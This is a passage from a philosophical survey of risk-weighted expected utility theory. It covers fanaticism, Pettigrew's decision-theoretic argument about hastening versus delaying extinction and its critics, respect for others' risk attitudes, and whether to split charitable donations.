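None of these devices removes everything that people find objectionable about fanaticism. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, observes that real choices are rarely between a sure thing and a tiny chance. A voter, for example, slightly raises a candidate's already substantial chance of winning, and gives up an hour of television she could have watched whoever won. Tail discounting and r(p) = p² both treat such a shift in the middle of the probability range much as expected value theory does. Under r(p) = p², raising the chance of a prize from zero to one in a million adds 10^−12 to r, but raising it from 50% by the same amount adds about 10^−6. In the second case, a prize slightly more than a million times as large as a sure benefit is enough to justify giving up the benefit,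 just as under expected value theory.

Tarsney also proves that nobody can consistently refuse all such trades. Suppose a person always prefers a certain extra unit of good to a shift of 1/1,000 in the probability of any prize. She starts with 1,001 units in each of a thousand equally likely states. After the first trade, she has 1 unit in the first state and 1,002 in every other. After the second, she has 2 units in each of the first two states and 1,003 in the rest. Each trade adds one unit everywhere and moves a probability of 1/1,000 from a very good outcome to a much worse one, so she accepts it. After a thousand trades she has 1,000 units in every state, one fewer than she started with. Tarsney concludes that people who dislike fanaticism should have incomplete preferences, leaving some of these choices unranked. That advice is hard to reconcile with REU, which gives every finite gamble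 a number and so ranks them all.

### Accepting fanaticism

Perhaps, then, a defender of REU should accept that it is fanatical. Wilkinson (*In defence of fanaticism*) argues that the alternatives are worse. He distrusts the intuition against fanaticism because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study he cites, subjects would not pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. This evidence weakens the intuition, but people can give a 1% risk its proper weight and still object to fanaticism.

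Wilkinson's main argument concerns events that nobody can change. Suppose a person is very uncertain how much good there was in the ancient Indus Valley. If that uncertainty is spread widely enough, adding it to both a long shot and a sure good makes the long shot stochastically dominate, so she must prefer it. But if she rejects fanaticism, she also knows that she would not prefer the long shot once she had studied the Indus Valley and learned the answer, whatever it was. Wilkinson finds this inconsistency more absurd than fanaticism.

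REU has the same problem even though it is fanatical, and the problem arises even with an ordinary coin toss. With r(p) = p² and linear utility, a sure 3 is better than an even chance of 10 or nothing, which is worth 2.5. Now suppose the distant past contained either 0 or 100 units of good, with equal probability. Counting the past, the sure 3 is worth 28 and the gamble 28.75, so the gamble is better. Yet someone who follows REU would choose the sure 3 if she learned how much good the past contained, whichever amount it was. Wilkinson's argument is therefore a poor reason for a defender of REU to welcome the theory's fanaticism.

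Russell doubts the argument on other grounds. He considers a closely related principle, that adding the same distant lives to two options never changes their ranking, and shows that it is inconsistent with stochastic dominance once St. Petersburg lotteries are allowed. Let W yield 2^n lives, and toss one extra coin. Lottery X yields one life if the extra coin lands heads and twice W's result minus one if it lands tails, and Y does the reverse. X and Y each have the same outcome probabilities as a game that always yields one life fewer than W, so by stochastic dominance W is better than either. By the principle, two copies of W are then better than X and Y together. But X and Y together always yield twice W's result, as two copies of W do.

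Fanaticism conflicts with dominance in another way. Beckstead and Thomas prove that if "at least as good as" is transitive, any reckless theory must reject one of two principles. The first is that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well in every case. The second is that a gamble is better than another if it is better than every possible outcome of the other. REU satisfies the first principle but violates the second. Suppose someone with r(p) = p² has already played the 4^n game and won. She would exchange any prize for a fresh play, because a fresh play has infinite REU. But before the first play, the two plays are equally good. With the original prizes, she would exchange only a prize of 2 for a fresh play, which is worth 3.

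## What does this kind of risk aversion imply for setting priorities?

A charity that promises a 0.001 chance of doing enormous good may create a small chance of an otherwise impossible outcome or, as with Tarsney's voter, slightly raise the chance of one that was already possible. Expected value theory gives the outcome a weight of 0.001 in both cases, but under r(p) = p² the weights differ widely.

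| Chance before | Chance after | Weight on the outcome | Compared with expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | one thousandth |
| 0.1 | 0.101 | 0.000201 | about a fifth |
| 0.9 | 0.901 | 0.001801 | 1.8 times |

The long shots that make fanaticism troubling belong in the first row, but work on reducing the risk of human extinction often belongs further down. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving the century, and survival would be good. A project that raises this chance to 90.1% is worth 1.8 times as much to someone with this risk function as to an expected value maximizer. If the chance of survival were 10%, the same improvement would be worth about a fifth as much to her as to the maximizer. Whether this kind of risk aversion favors such projects therefore depends on the starting probability.

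### Futures worse than extinction

That calculation assumes that survival would be good, which is not certain. Suppose the future would be worth V with probability 1 − q and −V with probability q, while extinction is worth 0. Cardiff University's *Choosing a future for humanity* describes a choice of this kind, in which survival could lead to a trillion happy lives or a trillion miserable ones. Extinction has the higher expected value only if q is above 0.5. The REU of survival is −V + 2V·r(1 − q), and with r(p) = p² this is negative once q exceeds about 0.29. A person with this risk function would prefer certain extinction to a future with a 70% chance of going very well and a 30% chance of going equally badly.

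Donors do not face that choice, however. They can only shift the probabilities a little, and the answer for small shifts can be different. Let p be the overall chance of the good future and m the overall chance of the terrible one. If a project lowers the risk of extinction without changing what survival would be like, it raises p and m by the same small proportion. With r(p) = p^k, the gain from the good future is proportional to p^k and the loss from the terrible one to m(1 − m)^(k−1), which is close to m when m is small. The project therefore raises REU when

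p^k > m(1 − m)^(k−1)

Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of survival and q is 0.4. Then p is 0.54 and m is 0.36, and with k = 2 the left side is about 0.29 and the right side about 0.23. So someone who would choose certain extinction over certain survival should still pay for a slight reduction in a 10% risk of extinction, which means that her attitude to the human future as a whole does not determine what she should fund.

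### Pettigrew's case for hastening extinction

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) uses a model of small shifts to challenge longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are to ensure that humanity has a long future and that the lives in it go well. He grants two assumptions that longtermists often make: that the value of an outcome is its total happiness minus its total suffering, and that only the value of outcomes matters morally. But he rejects a third, that morality requires people to maximize expected value.

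His donor can keep her money, give it to a Happy Future Fund that lowers the probability of extinction in the next century by 1 in 100,000, or give it to a Quiet End Foundation that peacefully raises that probability by the same amount. There are four possible futures, with utilities measured in years of extremely happy human life and probabilities that assume she does nothing.

| Future | Utility | Probability |
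|---|---|---|
| Long and happy: 10 billion people at a time for a billion years | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling: long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^11 | about 0.99 |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

Each donation changes the probabilities of the three survival futures by the same proportion. A donation to the Happy Future Fund therefore makes the miserable future slightly more likely, but it adds a hundred times as much to the probability of the happy one. It raises expected value by about a billion happy years. Pettigrew compares this with saving a hundred young children, which would add around 7,000 years of life.

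Now suppose the donor's risk function is p^1.5, which is less risk-averse than p². The happy future gets a weight of about 3.2 × 10^−8 and the miserable one about 1.5 × 10^−7, nearly five times as much, even though the miserable future is a hundred times less likely. For her, the Happy Future Fund's effect on the happy future is worth about 4.8 million units and its effect on the middling future about 1.5 million, but the added risk of misery subtracts about 15.2 million, leaving a net loss of 8.9 million. The Quiet End Foundation produces a gain of the same size, so it ranks first, doing nothing second and the Happy Future Fund last. Pettigrew states this ranking for exponents above 1.5, but in his model it already holds above about 1.41.

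Pettigrew does not recommend that anyone act on the result. Many people will take it as a refutation of the longtermist's theory of value or of the view that only outcomes matter, but he says he does not know what to conclude.

### How much depends on the numbers

Pettigrew varies several of his assumptions. With an exponent of 1.5 or more, the Quiet End Foundation still ranks above the Happy Future Fund whatever the initial probability of extinction, and when the donation has a much larger or smaller effect. It also ranks higher with an exponent of 1.5 if art, science and other achievements make the happy future 2.5 times as valuable, and with an exponent of 1.6 if they make it 8 times as valuable.

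The verdict is much more sensitive to the probability of the happy future. If that probability is 1 in 40,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, and the probability of the miserable future stays the same, the Happy Future Fund wins at an exponent of 1.5. If the probabilities are instead 10% and 0.1%, which keeps the happy future a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, the fund wins even with r(p) = p², because p² is then 0.01, ten times m. Pettigrew's conclusion therefore depends on both moderate risk aversion and the assumption that the best future is so unlikely that r reduces its weight almost to zero. Many longtermists would reject the second assumption.

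A further objection is that the donor has better options. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, point out that someone who fears a miserable future could work against its likely causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. Whatever one's attitude to risk, a given reduction in the chance of that future is better if it makes the happy or middling futures more likely than if it makes extinction more likely. On Pettigrew's own figures, with an exponent of 1.5, moving a probability of 6 in 10 trillion from the miserable future to the middling one would do as much good as the Quiet End Foundation does.

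Pettigrew anticipates part of this objection. He replies that if the Happy Future Fund also spends money on improving the future, the Quiet End Foundation can do the same. In one version of his model, both charities roughly double the probability of the happy future and divide that of the miserable one by n. With an exponent of 1.5, the Happy Future Fund ranks higher once n grows a little. With an exponent of 1.7, the Quiet End Foundation ranks higher until n is nearly 5, and with an exponent of 2 it still ranks higher when n is 9. This answers a defender of the Happy Future Fund, but a donor could give all her money to improving the future and none to changing the probability of extinction.

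Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also doubt that humanity could end peacefully. Voluntary extinction would require everyone to stop having children. More realistic methods, such as war or runaway climate change, would make life worse for any survivors and so could raise the chance of the miserable future.

They do accept that REU weakens one reason for delay. Suppose our planet and another each face a 30% chance of dystopia, worth −100, and a 70% chance of utopia, worth 100, and the outcome will be the same on both. Humanity can end itself now, or it can wait for a technology that has an even chance of letting it prevent civilization on the other planet too, and then end itself whether or not the technology works. With r(p) = p², preventing civilization on both planets has a value of 0 and leaving both alone has a value of −4. Ending humanity now has a value of −2, but waiting has a value of −15.5.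 The chance to prevent civilization on the other planet makes the plan worse because it removes more weight from the possible utopia than from the possible dystopia.

### Does the verdict discredit the theory?

Some readers will think that any theory that recommends hastening extinction to avoid a 1 in 10 million risk must be wrong. In reply to a critic, Pettigrew has said that expected utility theory also gives strange advice about the far future, and that people may recoil from his conclusion because they are not total utilitarians. The first point is fair, since in his model expected value theory would rank adding 1 in 10 billion to the chance of the happy future above saving a million children now.

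The reply still leaves REU weaker, because much of the case for it rests on ordinary judgments about risk, such as those in Allais's problem. If REU clashes with equally firm judgments elsewhere, it loses some of that support. A defender of REU would do better to say that the verdict comes mainly from the probabilities. The second point does not help much either, since someone who is not a utilitarian can still believe that the worst futures would be as bad as the best would be good.

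### Whose attitude to risk should count?

So far the argument applies only to donors who are risk-averse. Pettigrew extends it to everyone with the example of eight hikers roped together on a mountain. The leader must decide whether to continue up a dangerous slope, and if she falls, the others will be badly hurt. The hikers agree about the probabilities and about how good each outcome would be, but five would continue and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, which suggests that a person who exposes others to harm should give extra weight to the more risk-averse among them. Since most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, even a risk-neutral donor may have to choose as a risk-averse one would.

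Pettigrew modifies a principle of Buchak's. As Mogensen explains in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (2024), Buchak holds that when we don't know a person's attitude to risk, we should choose for them as if they had the most risk-avoidant attitude that is reasonable. She suggests that giving the worse half of the outcomes five times as much weight as the better half is close to the limit. That means r(1/2) = 1/6, or an exponent of about 2.6 if r is a power function. Pettigrew considers this default too strong, since a one-in-a-million possibility that someone is very cautious would determine the choice. He proposes combining people's attitudes instead, perhaps by taking an average of their risk functions that gives more weight to the more cautious ones.

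That averaging method undermines Pettigrew's second argument, because averaging risk functions also averages the values they give to a donation. A risk-neutral person sees a gain of about a billion from the Happy Future Fund, while someone with the risk function p^1.5 sees a loss of 8.9 million. If risk-neutral people get 1% of the weight and people with p^1.5 get the rest, the Happy Future Fund wins. With p², 2% is enough. To keep his argument, Pettigrew would have to give the cautious majority almost all the weight or combine attitudes in a different way.

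Kowalczyk and Venkatesh question whether other people's attitudes to risk should count at all. They think a duty not to impose serious risks of harm without consent explains the hiking case more naturally. It also explains why a doctor may perform a risky but beneficial procedure on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing how cautious the patient is.

They also raise a version of Derek Parfit's non-identity problem, which arises because our choices affect who will be born. Suppose a woman can have a child in her turbulent twenties who would have equal chances of a very happy and a very unhappy life, and who would grow up to be risk-averse. Or she can wait until her thirties and have a different child, who would certainly have a merely satisfactory life and would grow up to be risk-seeking. Whichever she chooses, the resulting child's attitude to risk implies that she should have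 chosen otherwise, since the risk-averse child's attitude favors waiting and the risk-seeking child's favors the gamble.

A decision-maker could instead judge each option by the attitudes to risk of the people who would exist if she chose it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that this can favor raising a child in a slightly worse place merely because children who grow up there learn to like risk. Pettigrew could avoid this result if every possible population were equally cautious, but he gives no reason to expect that.

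Mogensen raises a deeper problem about what respecting people's attitudes to risk requires. An earlier version of the paper (Mogensen 2022) gives a simple example. Two people, each with the risk function p², both have a welfare of 5. A fair coin toss would give one of them 11 and the other 0. Total welfare would certainly rise from 10 to 11, so anyone who applies REU to total welfare must toss the coin. But each person values the toss at only 2.75 and would rather keep the 5. Respecting their attitudes therefore means not tossing the coin, even though this certainly produces less total welfare.

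Pettigrew's argument applies REU to total welfare, so it recommends the toss. According to Mogensen, Pettigrew replies that we owe people a justification for our choice of risk function, but not for the choice that follows from it, since morality may already settle how to value outcomes. Mogensen finds this unconvincing. When total welfare is the same whatever happens, every risk function ranks the options equally, so appealing to people's own risk function cannot justify choosing the option they all like less. This seems right. A person who objects to a gamble is unlikely to be satisfied that someone used her risk function to evaluate total welfare, where another person's gain offsets her loss.

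Mogensen argues that the obvious alternative, calculating REU separately for each person and adding up the results, fails for choices about extinction, because a person who might never exist has no level of welfare in the outcomes where she doesn't exist. Counting only people who are certain to exist would make the principle almost irrelevant to the far future. Treating nonexistence as a welfare of zero would give every possible person an REU, but Mogensen finds it incredible that people who do not exist have any level of welfare.

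A third proposal evaluates each possible population separately, using its members' own REUs on the assumption that they exist, and then applies REU again to the results. In Mogensen's example, adding one person with a life worth living, and changing nothing else, lowers the value of a gamble from 6.67 to 4.56. With the extra person, two outcomes contain the same population, so the method groups them and applies the risk function to that group twice. Thoma and Weisberg's objection about grouping outcomes therefore applies here too, in a way that matters for policy.

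Buchak (2026) argues that taking risks for another person is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens among people. She uses this connection to derive principles for cases where we know the person's attitude to risk and cases where we do not.

### Dividing money between charities

REU also bears on less dramatic decisions, such as how to give to charity. An expected value maximizer who wants her donation to do the most good should usually give all of it to the most promising charity, as long as each extra dollar does as much good as the first. Buchak's *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* argues that risk aversion can be a good reason to divide the money. In her model, a donor has $200 for two charities, and every $100 given to a charity does either 1 or 2 units of good, depending on how effective that charity turns out to be.

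Suppose the charities' results are independent, each has an even chance of being the more effective kind, and nothing else in the world is uncertain. Giving everything to one charity produces 2 or 4 units with equal probability, which is worth 2.5 under r(p) = p². Splitting the money evenly most likely produces 3 units and is worth 2.625. The split is still better even if one charity's chance of being the more effective kind is 60%.

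Buchak's paper gives ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing the probabilities, as a second reason to divide donations. Suppose the donor knows only that the first charity's chance of being highly effective is between 0.3 and 0.7, and that the second's chance is 1 minus the first's. Giving everything to either one has an expected value between 2.6 and 3.4, while an even split has an expected value of exactly 3. A donor who gives more weight to the bottom of the range than to the top will prefer the split, even if she is not averse to ordinary risk.

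Snowden (2019) rejects the first reason in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, arguing that risk aversion should not affect choices about other people's welfare. A donor should therefore maximize expected welfare and, in simple cases, give to only one charity. Someone who accepts REU for moral choices will disagree, but even then the case for dividing a small donation is weak. REU applies to the total good in the world, and that total is far more uncertain than the effect of $200. If a charity's success is independent of how well the rest of the world goes, the risk function makes almost no difference to the donation's value, much as a long run of other gambles brings REU close to expected value.

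It matters whether the donation helps when things are already going badly. Suppose a small gift has a 10% chance of adding 1 unit of good. Under the risk function p², it is worth 0.19 if it adds that unit only in the worst tenth of possible worlds, but 0.01 if it does so only in the best tenth. A risk-averse donor thus has reason to favor projects that would help after a disaster over equally promising projects that would slightly improve a flourishing world.

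### Avoiding bad outcomes and making a difference

Many donors who call themselves risk-averse mean that they do not want their money to achieve nothing, which is different from being averse to bad outcomes. One can represent this attitude by applying the risk function to the difference the donation makes, ignoring how good the world would be without it. For a project that raises humanity's chance of survival from 90% to 90.1%, the difference is a 0.001 chance of saving the future, which gets a weight of 0.000001 under p². A donor who is averse to bad outcomes gives the same project a weight of 0.0018, about 1,800 times as much. The donor who wants to avoid achieving nothing would probably prefer a charity whose benefits are nearly certain, while the donor who is averse to bad outcomes may care more about preventing extinction than an expected value maximizer does.

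Aversion to making no difference can also defeat a group's own aims. Imagine a thousand donors who can each either do 1 unit of good for certain or buy one of a thousand lottery tickets, exactly one of which will produce 10,000 units. If each donor applies p² to her own difference, a ticket is worth only 0.01 units to her, so they all choose the certain unit and together produce 1,000. If they all bought tickets, they would be certain to produce 10,000. A donor who applies p² to the total good would buy a ticket if she expected at least fifty others to do so, because a ticket counts for more when it adds to a chance that is already substantial.
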